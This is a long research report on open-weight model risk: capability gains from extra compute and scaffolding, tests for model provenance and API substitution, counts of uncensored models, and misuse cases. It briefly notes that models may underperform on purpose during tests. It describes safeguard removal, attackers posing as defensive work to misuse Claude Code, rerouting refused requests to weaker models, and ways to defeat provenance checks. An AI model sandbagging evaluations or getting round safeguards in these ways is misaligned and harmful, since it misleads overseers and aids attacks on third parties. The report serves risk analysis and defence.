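Wei and colleagues measured the effect in computer security, starting with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. They assumed an attacker could use one H100 chip for eight hours, at a total cost of less than $36, but could not use a stronger model or expert advice. The main test was 36 capture-the-flag puzzles from a competition for high school students. The original agent solved 58% of them in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds.

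The team tried five ways to improve the model's performance. Four left the weights unchanged: giving the model more attempts, giving it more rounds, having it add hints to its own instructions after a failed attempt, and having it redesign its scaffolding. The fifth fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful runs.

Within the eight hours, adding hints after each failure worked best. It improved the result by more than 40% relative to the baseline, which would put the result above 81%. This method needs only one more call to the model per attempt, and it beat simply trying again.

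Part of the gain comes from having several tries. Wei and colleagues count a puzzle as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. For plain repetition, they estimate the chance from a larger number of recorded runs, n, of which c succeeded:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If 3 of 12 runs succeeded, one attempt has a 25% chance of success. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 126/792, or about 84%, although the model is no better on any single attempt.

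Those extra tries help little against a live target, such as a login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand by fine-tuning it or redesigning its scaffolding. Both methods helped in the experiments, but they took more computing, and the redesigned versions varied a lot in quality. Against such targets, an attacker with a small computing budget loses most of the gain that extra tries would otherwise provide.

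The gains also shrank as the team added rounds and attempts, partly because the agent would get stuck repeating one command. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep adding rounds and attempts until the score stops rising, and that they show it has stopped.

### Simulated networks and larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses much harder exercises. One is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

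AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The model had changed, so this rise is not evidence about tools or running time. That evidence comes from tests of how far one model gets as its budget grows. AISI measures the budget in tokens, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes.

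No model that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have concluded that none of them could complete it. The Mythos Preview tested in April was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit.

Working with the testing company Irregular, AISI found the same pattern on its shorter security tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size costs more. A run with the 50-million-token limit was still affordable, at about $10 on average and never more than $60.

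AISI also expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the most capable models. When AISI described the suite in May, its longest task took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure seems to be partly an extrapolation.

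All this computing is tiny compared with training. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so 50 million tokens through a model with 100 billion weights take about 10^19 operations, a millionth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Even if a law added running compute to training compute, the total would barely change.

Only the provider of a hosted model can cap these budgets, so it matters how far open-weight models lag behind. In tests that AISI published in July 2026, open-weight models trailed the leading models in computer security by less than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured in 2025. AISI does not take this to mean that open-weight models will soon match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

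### Where more software and time stop helping

Larger budgets help with some tasks more than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On the five benchmarks outside computer security, six models had the same basic scaffolding, budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. In one of two versions of the experiment, the models were told whether each answer was right. Scores on mathematics, command-line tasks and expert-level questions kept rising well past the budgets normally used in published evaluations. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

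AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. A model can't use software to check whether a laboratory procedure would work, so the gains seen in computer security may not carry over to hazardous biology. Web browsing helped with biology questions in the gpt-oss experiments, but that gain came from looking things up.

Some gains shrink or disappear as models improve. Davidson and colleagues found smaller benefits from step-by-step prompting when they repeated their estimates with more recent models. The newer Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's short suite every time with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget couldn't improve its score. On harder tasks, however, newer models usually gain more from a large budget than older ones did. A regulator therefore can't assume that the gain measured on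 one model will apply to the next.

The security results also come from easy targets. On AISI's ranges, the model starts with network access, faces no defenders who respond, and incurs no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that this later model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% on evasion, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

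## What can be detected before release and at the time of use

The experiments described so far show what certain changes did to certain models, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider every change that anyone may make later. Tests before release solve part of this problem. For the rest, someone who finds a changed copy has to work out which model it came from and what it can do.

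### Why a test before release settles so little

As with the retraining experiments, a failed attack shows only that one attempt did not work. The testers may have chosen poor training data, stopped too early or given the model the wrong tools. A model may also perform below its real ability during a test.

Defences against retraining tend to look weaker when tested by researchers who didn't invent them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the defences that developers add after a model's main training. The inventors of these defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other researchers attack the defences, they usually last no more than a few hundred training steps. The units differ, since one step can use many examples, but the review treats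 the outside results as clearly worse.

Testers can't try every way of modifying a model. Retraining alone involves choosing a method, data and a learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Five methods, forty datasets and ten learning rates would make 2,000 combinations. O'Brien and colleagues needed 34 chip-hours for one attack on a small model, so trying all 2,000 at that rate would take 68,000 chip-hours. Someone modifying a model can also delete some of the weights, store them less precisely, or combine several kinds of change. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet know which attacks a tester can safely skip.

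A tester also cannot list methods and tools that do not exist yet, so a result applies only to one file, one set of methods and one date. It can go out of date without any retraining, as GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games did when OpenAI changed two settings.

Even when a test correctly shows that a model lacks some knowledge, it is hard to judge whether the model is safe, because it may be able to look the knowledge up. Human experts are better than novices at searching the web for technical answers, so a model trained without a subject would probably search worse than one that knows it. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

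### Safety margins and their price

Testers can take precautions without certainty. They can test deliberately modified versions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and apply precautions well below the score they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues proposed this "safety buffer". Suppose a regulator regards 80% on some test as dangerous, and improvements after release have so far added at most 20 points. Applying precautions from 60% would cover gains as large as any seen so far.

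The margin makes pre-release tests far more useful, but it also restricts models that would never have become dangerous. A model that scores 62% and never gains more than five points would carry the same restrictions as one that goes on to reach 82%, and those restrictions would limit people with legitimate uses. The right size for the margin is also hard to find. New software moved GPT-6 Astra's score on puzzle games by more than 35 points, while OpenAI's extra attempts to raise gpt-oss's score on security puzzles gained four points at most, so a margin wide enough for the first case would be far too wide for the second.

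The provider of a hosted model can start with a narrow safety margin and tighten its safeguards when new methods appear. The margin for an open-weight model has to last as long as people keep using copies of it.

Testing modified versions takes chips, specialist data and people who know how to attack a model, and the testers then have to keep the dangerous version secure. Few developers report doing it. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. The documentation for six described, at least briefly, how the developer had selected training data for safety. Only gpt-oss came with tests of a deliberately modified version. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them, but outsiders have no results to rely on for those nine families.

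Testing the derivatives too would take even more work. Each fine-tuned version is a new file with its own abilities, and there are far too many to attack one by one.

A developer can also release in stages, first hosting the model on its own servers and later publishing the weights. If customers can fine-tune the hosted version, the developer sees what real users try to turn it into and can still decide not to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using this method would not want to restrict the fine-tuning data much, because the aim is to observe realistic misuse. This delays the release of the weights, and the trial reveals only what people tried while it ran, so an attacker can avoid detection by waiting until the weights are published. None of the ten developers reported a staged release.

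### Records and file hashes

After release, the simplest way to identify a model is to read what its developer wrote about it. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) used published documents to try to reconstruct the ancestry of 15 model families, recording every model, dataset, website or test that had fed into each family, and how. They traced 2,778 links by hand among 1,161 items, some of which were nine steps away from the finished model. The map for one family, OLMo 3, had 1,357 links.

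Records can show connections that leave no mark in the weights. For example, Hong and colleagues found in Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4 that an early version of the model had accidentally been trained on invented statements produced by Claude 3 and then repeated them. But the information is scattered across many documents, developers do not always disclose their sources, and people who modify a model can lie.

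A developer could in principle prove mathematically some facts about how it trained a model, such as that it left out certain data, by publishing a cryptographic certificate that does not reveal the data itself. Such proofs would suit legal categories that depend on how a model was trained. However, Casper and colleagues judge that producing them currently takes too much computing for models with billions of weights and trillions of pieces of training data.

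Checking a file hash takes much less computation. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Identical files always give the same code, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. A site that keeps the hashes of known hazardous models can check each upload almost instantly, with practically no false alarms. The method needs the file itself and an earlier copy to compare it with. Any change to the file prevents a match, even a harmless conversion to another format, so a file that matches nothing may still contain a known hazardous model.

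### Watermarks in the weights

A watermark is an identifying mark that the developer adds to a model before release. It can be a behaviour, such as a telltale answer to a particular request. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to state its name and version when asked who it is. Anyone who can send the model requests can check for this kind of watermark. A developer can also hide a faint numerical pattern in the weights, which an inspector can find only with access to the weights file and usually with the developer's help.

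A watermark in a model's weights is different from one in the text it generates. Many text watermarks come from the software that picks each word, so a user who downloads the model can switch them off, like any external filter.

Marks in the weights are harder to remove, but ordinary changes can still erase them. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which watermarks meant to identify a model's output became undetectable after fine-tuning, merging, compression or the removal of some weights. Other designs have resisted removal well, but remain vulnerable to combinations of changes and to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers. Researchers have no standard test for comparing designs under realistic sequences of changes, so there is no general error rate. Watermarks also can't help trace models already in circulation without them, and none of the ten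 developers in the review mentioned any method for tracing its models.

### Comparing two sets of weights

An inspector who has two model files can compare the numbers in them to find out whether one model descends from the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that relies on training starting from random numbers. Each layer of a network contains thousands of calculating units, and their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units together with their connections doesn't change the model's behaviour. Two models with separate random starts will therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas fine-tuning a model leaves its units roughly where they were.

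The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then measures how well the pairing follows the original order. From this it calculates a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this strong if the two models had started independently. A tiny p-value means they almost certainly share an origin.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its parent. Because the p-values are exact, an inspector can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. Even at a rate of one in a million, the test would have identified the related pairs.

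Someone can defeat this version of the test by rearranging a model's internal parts without changing its behaviour. The team therefore designed a second test that first lines up the parts of the two models. It has no mathematical guarantee, but it behaved as it should on the 141 unrelated pairs and still recognised a derivative after the researchers replaced and retrained individual layers. It also works on models with different architectures, and it identified the layers that Meta had reused from one Llama model in a smaller one.

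Both tests treat a distilled model as independent because its weights start from their own random values. This is correct by the researchers' definition, but it means that someone could pass a dangerous ability to a new model by training it on another model's answers, and comparing the two models' weights would show no relation. According to Casper and colleagues, merged models with several parents are another unsolved case. They add that one comparison takes little computation, but mapping a whole site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

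### Inferring descent from answers

Often the inspector has no file, only a service that answers requests. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, proposed a test for this situation. The inspector sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, to its possible parent and to a set of unrelated "control" models, and records the next token each one produces. The similarity between two models is the share of prompts on which they agree:

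similarity = matching answers / number of prompts

Unrelated models also agree quite often, so no fixed level of agreement proves that one model was derived from another. The test reports a candidate as the parent only if the suspect model agrees with it significantly more than with every control model.

The evaluation covered more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the true relationships, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. Using more prompts helped the test find more derivatives, but it also brought out small similarities between unrelated models, which produced more false matches. The choice of control models mattered even more. With only four chosen at random, the share of reported relationships that were real fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other.

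These figures come from favourable conditions. The largest models had 4 billion weights, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b, and Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin. Heavy retraining or deliberate disguise can remove the resemblance. Zhu and colleagues also found evidence that outputs are less reliable than weights for identifying a model's parent. By one common measure, CodeLlama's outputs differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the outputs of two unrelated models differed from each other. The two studies are compatible because Nikolić's team compares a suspect with many controls. Even so, the true parent was not the closest match in 7% of cases in one collection and 11% in the other.

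*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests, with exact error rates, of whether a model or a piece of text is independent of a developer's model. The tests require the developer's training data, which many companies are reluctant to disclose because they fear copyright claims or competitors. They also require either a lot of text or the retraining of several models.

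### Which model an online service really runs

A company that rents out access to a named model may be running a compressed, altered or entirely different one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) showed how a customer can check by collecting answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. Because a model usually picks its words partly at random, two sets of answers will not be identical even if they come from the same model. The test therefore checks whether answers from different sources differ more, position by position, than answers from the same source do.

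The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 5%. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compression and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. It also detected a fine-tuned model more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and tested on Wikipedia passages. In the summer of 2024, the researchers checked 31 services offering Llama models, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

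A test that compares a service's answers with the official model's can flag both a service that compresses the model to save money and one that has removed its refusals, so a difference alone does not show danger. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found that some answered differently from the official versions. It warns that a service that passes has matched only on the prompts used, so passing is also limited evidence.

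A dishonest service might recognise a test and answer it with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test whose requests look like ordinary traffic. They tried to detect changes including harmful fine-tuning, and reported better detection than earlier methods for the same number of requests.

Later work disputes how well these checks perform in practice. Honest services also differ, because they use different randomness settings, discourage repetition to different degrees or add their own standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allowed for this variation when setting the alarm level. Adapted versions of both earlier tests then detected nothing when a service answered 10% of requests with a cheaper model. The company was comparing rival tests with its own product,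 and replacing a tenth of the answers is harder to detect than replacing them all. But the objection is sound, because a test that also flags honest services is of little use.

The company's own method first adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, then counts individual answers that the named model would have been very unlikely to write. On 26 honest services, its highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a tenth of 200 requests were diverted to a substitute model, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 set-ups. It detected nothing in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. None of the six substitutes was a hazardous fine-tuned derivative, which could be at least as close to the original as an older release is.

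*KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of what they know, reports detecting all 155 substitutions it tried, with no false alarms in 16 control tests. Sixteen tests are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is very low, because even a true rate of 17% would leave about a 5% chance of seeing none.

All of these checks work only if there is a claim to verify. If a service offers a derivative under a new name and doesn't disclose its origin, an inspector has no trusted copy to compare it with and must instead test whether it was derived from a known model.

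### Why most alarms could be false

A hypothetical site hosts 100,000 models, of which 500 (0.5%) are hazardous derivatives. A test catches 95% of the hazardous models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 475 hazardous models and 995 harmless ones, so only about 32% of the 1,470 flagged models are hazardous. Deleting every flagged model would remove about two harmless models for every hazardous one and leave 25 hazardous ones on the site.

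In general, if p is the share of hazardous models, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged models that are hazardous is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

These numbers are invented, but they show why reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would lift the share from 32% to only 33%, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would lift it to 83%. With a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, the highest that *API-TAIL* recorded for an honest service, the share would fall to about 6%.

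The same arithmetic applies to the results of Nikolić and colleagues. In the larger of their two collections, 383 of 531 models were derivatives. Where a model's descendants are rarer, a smaller share of the reported relationships would be real, even if the test worked just as well.

A second test can help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, applying it to the 1,470 flagged models would leave about 451 hazardous and 10 harmless models flagged. But the mistakes would probably overlap, because both tests may wrongly flag an unusual but harmless model.

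Comparing models' weights largely avoids this problem, because an inspector can require evidence strong enough to nearly eliminate false alarms. But it shows only whether one model descends from another, and none of the identification methods described here measures hazard directly. Most descendants of a powerful model may be harmless, and finding the dangerous ones requires testing what each can do, which involves the same difficulties as testing before release.

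### Who can observe what

The best detection methods need a model's weights, which the people who most need an answer often lack. Bengio and colleagues note that open-weight models spread through channels ranging from Hugging Face to dark-web forums, where no host will run a check. They also warn that very broad tracking could expose legitimate research and private use to surveillance, which is a reason not to give everyone full access. Victims are usually in the worst position, because they may have only a fraudulent message or the traces of a break-in, and too little text for a reliable test.

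The table shows what each party can normally see without special legal powers. A "hosting platform" is a site that distributes model files, and a "cloud company" is a firm that rents out computers.

| Party | Can usually observe | Usually cannot observe | Identification methods within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original provider | Its training data, training compute and test results; requests and fine-tuning on its own servers | Private copies of an open-weight model, later changes to them and their use | All of them, once it has a suspect file or access to a suspect service |
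| Hosting platform | Uploaded files, the uploader's account and description, download counts | What happens after a download; copies shared elsewhere; whether a description is true | Hashes and comparison of weights; watermarks if the developer helps |
| Cloud company | The customer's account, the machines rented and the hours used; requests too, if it runs the model itself | The model's origin and purpose, when customers run their own software | Hashes and comparison of weights, but only if it may open the customer's files |
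| Regulator | Published files and documents, reports from companies, answers from public services | Unpublished derivatives and private use | Comparison of published weights; tests of public services |
| Victim | The harm, and any messages, images or computer logs left behind | The weights, the model's name and legal category, and often who used it | Very few; at best, a test of the text with the original developer's help |

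## Counts of modified models and reports of misuse

Most model files on Hugging Face are public and come with a description, so researchers have access to much of the same information as the company. Two teams have used this information to count models without working safeguards. Evidence about what people do with such models is scarcer and comes mainly from AI companies that monitor their own servers and security firms that investigate break-ins.

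### Twelve thousand repositories

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) at 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for material published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything from 15 accounts known for producing uncensored models. This gave 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that each have their own set of files). OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified 12,360 of them as linked to the removal of safeguards and rejected the other 30%.

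Of the 12,360 repositories, 3,471 held original uncensored models, whose trained refusals someone had deliberately removed. Another 8,164 held compressed copies of such models, 547 held merged models, and 178 held malicious datasets. No human checked GPT-5's sorting, and the team did not measure how often it was wrong. If one repository in ten did not belong, more than 11,000 would remain.

Two-thirds of the repositories are therefore copies. Compression stores each weight less precisely, so the model needs less memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for many laptops. Around 41% of the entries were small models with between 3 and 8 billion weights, which have limited knowledge to unblock.

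People published about 89 original uncensored models a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month in the following four and a half months, after software appeared that automates the work. The share of new repositories built on models from Chinese developers rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has stayed near half since then. Garcia and colleagues attribute this rise to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models. A law that bound only American and European developers would now miss about half of new uncensored models.

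### Why takedowns leave copies behind

At least 1,055 accounts produced uncensored models and at least 1,011 repackaged them, but only 24% of the producers did both. Each original led to an average of 2.4 compressed copies, but the number varied widely. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people.

These copies are in different accounts and formats and on other services, so a platform that removes the original deletes only one of several sources. A list of file hashes would not catch the copies, because compression changes the file. One of the three busiest repackaging accounts, which had published 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after Garcia and colleagues had collected their data. They state that these copies persist elsewhere but do not say how many.

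Garcia and colleagues see the repackagers as the bottleneck in the supply, because three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Acting against a few such accounts would affect more files than pursuing a thousand producers, most of whom published a single model. But only 364 of the more than 26,000 models published by one of the three accounts were uncensored copies, so closing it would mostly remove ordinary models. The operator of the busiest account runs a partly automated service that takes requests from users, and others could set up a similar service if that account were closed.

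### An earlier count, and what the platform flagged

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with 17,104 models on Hugging Face, most of which they found with search terms such as "uncensored". Many of the descriptions were incomplete. One model's page, for example, had no clear information about safeguards but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material. The team therefore mapped which other models and datasets each model came from. They then trained a classifier on 2,436 models they had already labelled, using this information as well as each model's own description.

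The classifier labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. It was right about 98.9% of the time on the labelled models, compared with 74% for a simple keyword search. The team also sent 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models. Those labelled uncensored answered 69% of the requests without refusing, and the others answered 23%, though some of the others were fairly permissive.

The totals from the two studies are similar, but the teams counted different things.

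| | Lin and colleagues | Garcia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Publication dates covered | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| What counts | Any model without proper safeguards, even if it never had any | Repositories linked to deliberate removal of safeguards, including copies, merges and datasets |
| Total | 11,598 models | 12,360 repositories |
| Share that are compressed copies | about 75% | 66% |
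| Check on the labels | Harmful requests to a sample of models | None |

The difference between 11,598 and 12,360 therefore does not measure growth. In a search by name, CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed on Hugging Face under "abliterated".

Of the 11,598 models, 1,916 (16.52%) carried the label "Not-For-All-Audiences", which Lin and colleagues treat as a sign that Hugging Face had found a breach of its content policy. The platform did not screen uploads for missing safeguards and acted only when users reported a model. The labelled models were still on the site when the team counted them. The team found that a third of the 11,598 models had spread to five other large platforms, where Hugging Face's label has no effect.

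The total includes models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a widely used base model that its developer released without safeguards, so there were none to remove. Most of the others were not obviously built for serious harm. According to their descriptions, 3,446 were for erotic role-play and 413, or less than 4%, were for offensive computer security. It would therefore be too harsh to conclude that the platform missed five violations out of six. Neither team tested how much the models could help with an attack or a weapon.

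### From files to users

The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. The ten most popular models account for 85 million of these, and Mistral-7B-v0.1 alone for 20 million. Only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads.

The Financial Times worked with Alice, an AI safety group, to test how easily an ordinary person could remove a model's safeguards. Its May 2026 article, published in Ireland by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reports that the Financial Times removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, but the test did not show that its answers would work.

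The article also reports 13 million downloads of altered models, a figure from the developer of the software that the newspaper used. The developer said that people had made more than 3,500 such models with the software, which would average about 3,700 downloads per model. The article offers no independent count, and 13 million downloads does not mean 13 million users, since one person can download several versions and a program can fetch the same file every day.

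*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used better data, because several of the researchers work at Hugging Face and had access to its internal records. They counted at most one download per user, per model and per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. A count of repositories would include the rest, more than half of the site's models, and give each the same weight as a model with a million users.

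Trained annotators examined 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads, and recorded whether each one came from an earlier model. Models made by ordinary fine-tuning received 21% of these downloads, models made by continuing the main training received 16%, and compressed versions received 4%. These shares add up to about 41%, but the researchers do not give a total and some models had gone through several rounds of changes, so the sum is only a rough guide. The sample also includes image and speech models.

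Derivatives are a normal part of how people use open-weight models, and nearly all downloads of them may have nothing to do with safeguards. Three organisations that mainly convert models into more convenient formats received over 22% of the downloads of recent models. A rule that treated every derivative as suspect would burden a large share of ordinary use. The records that could help to sort derivatives are also getting worse. The share of downloads that went to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

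### Software built on uncensored models

Software projects are somewhat closer to actual use. Garcia and colleagues searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 projects that used an uncensored model, recommended one or selected one by default. They classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category covering hacking, fraud, malware and content that exploits the absence of safeguards. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of the projects and computer security tools 16%. The projects averaged seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, for a total of about 11,600, so most were probably small.

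The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, before production of uncensored models jumped. Garcia and colleagues link the growth to a service that lets people install a ready-made model with a single command. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because general interest in AI software was also growing. If they are right, making uncensored models harder to install would do more than making them harder to produce.

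The malicious projects mostly combined an existing uncensored model with instructions, tools and an interface, without further changing the model's weights. Someone who examined only the model could not tell whether it was part of a malware generator or a writing aid for novelists.

Lin and colleagues also found 188 websites that appeared to offer uncensored text generation. They identified the models behind 65 of them by reading settings pages and user discussions and monitoring network traffic. At least 52 of these sites ran on open-weight uncensored models. One, an erotic role-play service, had renamed its models, which the team took as an attempt to hide their origin. The team traced 98 uncensored models to these services, which used 25 of them commercially despite licences that restricted commercial use. Those licence terms still applied, but a model's owner would have needed the same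 kind of investigation to discover the use.

### Misuse that Anthropic saw on its own servers

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic had noticed the activity on its own service two months earlier and banned the accounts. The attackers told the model that it was doing defensive work for a security firm and connected it to ordinary hacking tools, but they did not change its weights.

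A second disclosure, in September 2026, concerned biology. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned their accounts but said it could not assert that they meant harm. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity and found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning features.

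In May 2026, an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* that Anthropic investigated and found the work had links to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. Anthropic also found that the requests came through a go-between platform that used computers in the United States to evade its regional restrictions. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to other companies' models with weaker safeguards.

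The users in this case had hidden their status and were using the ordinary model. Anthropic's regional restrictions applied to these users throughout, but the company could enforce them only after it had uncovered the go-between. Even then, its records would not include the other models' answers. The operator later regained access with new identities and through resellers.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher from using its most capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Anthropic called the work clearly dual-use, because knowing which genetic changes make a virus dangerous can help scientists spot a natural threat early. It withheld the names of institutions and countries and the details of the techniques. That is sensible for security, but it means outsiders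 can't check whether all five cases count as misuse.

A law that regulated only modified models would not have covered the espionage or biology cases, because all of them involved Claude as Anthropic supplied it.

### Attacks in 14 countries with a DeepSeek model

The security company CrowdStrike reported in late October 2026 that a China-linked hacking group it calls Vapor Panda had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), a person chose the targets and stepped in at decision points, while AI agents selected and ran the commands. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and partly on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. CrowdStrike's evidence included transcripts of the operator's instructions to the agents.

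Press accounts of the finding mention no change to DeepSeek's weights. They also don't specify whether the group ran the model on its own machines or paid for an online service, which could have cut off the group's access.

The accounts agree that much of the practical ability came from an added software framework called ARTEX. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX gives a model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides work among several agents. It can connect to models from different companies, so blocking one model would not disable it. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies and a commercial edition remain in circulation, a problem that also affects takedowns of models.

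In one break-in, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview in April stopped at 100 million, so real attackers may use far more tokens than evaluators do. The comparison is rough because the attackers used several agents at once and AISI counted tokens written as well as read.

The number of victims is uncertain. CrowdStrike's report confirmed attackers were active inside the systems of nine organisations. The company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, but that figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks, and National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) shows that its advice on this campaign recommends the kind of software it sells. This commercial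 interest is a reason to prefer the nine confirmed cases to the larger estimate, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, from August 2026, reports that the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs showing Chinese hackers using DeepSeek at several stages of their attacks. TeamT5 could not always identify the model. In one attack on a Taiwanese company's email system, it could say only that the hackers had used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek. TeamT5's chief analyst said that hackers liked DeepSeek because its safeguards were weak. If so, hackers would have little reason to remove the safeguards. The firm had recorded no attack that used Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run.

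In November 2026, the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of their recent models after a Chinese proposal to ban exports of such technology.

### Misuse that nobody reports

None of these reports shows that a hazardous modified model caused a particular harm. That could be because such cases are rare or because they happen on private machines, where no provider can see them.

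Suppose that 100 people misuse hosted models and 400 misuse models on their own machines. If providers discover 20% of the first group and investigators discover 1% of the second, the public will hear of 20 hosted cases and 4 private ones. Hosted models would then account for 83% of the reports but only 20% of the misuse. These numbers are invented. The true detection rates are unknown, so nobody can use the reports to calculate how much misuse occurs in each group.

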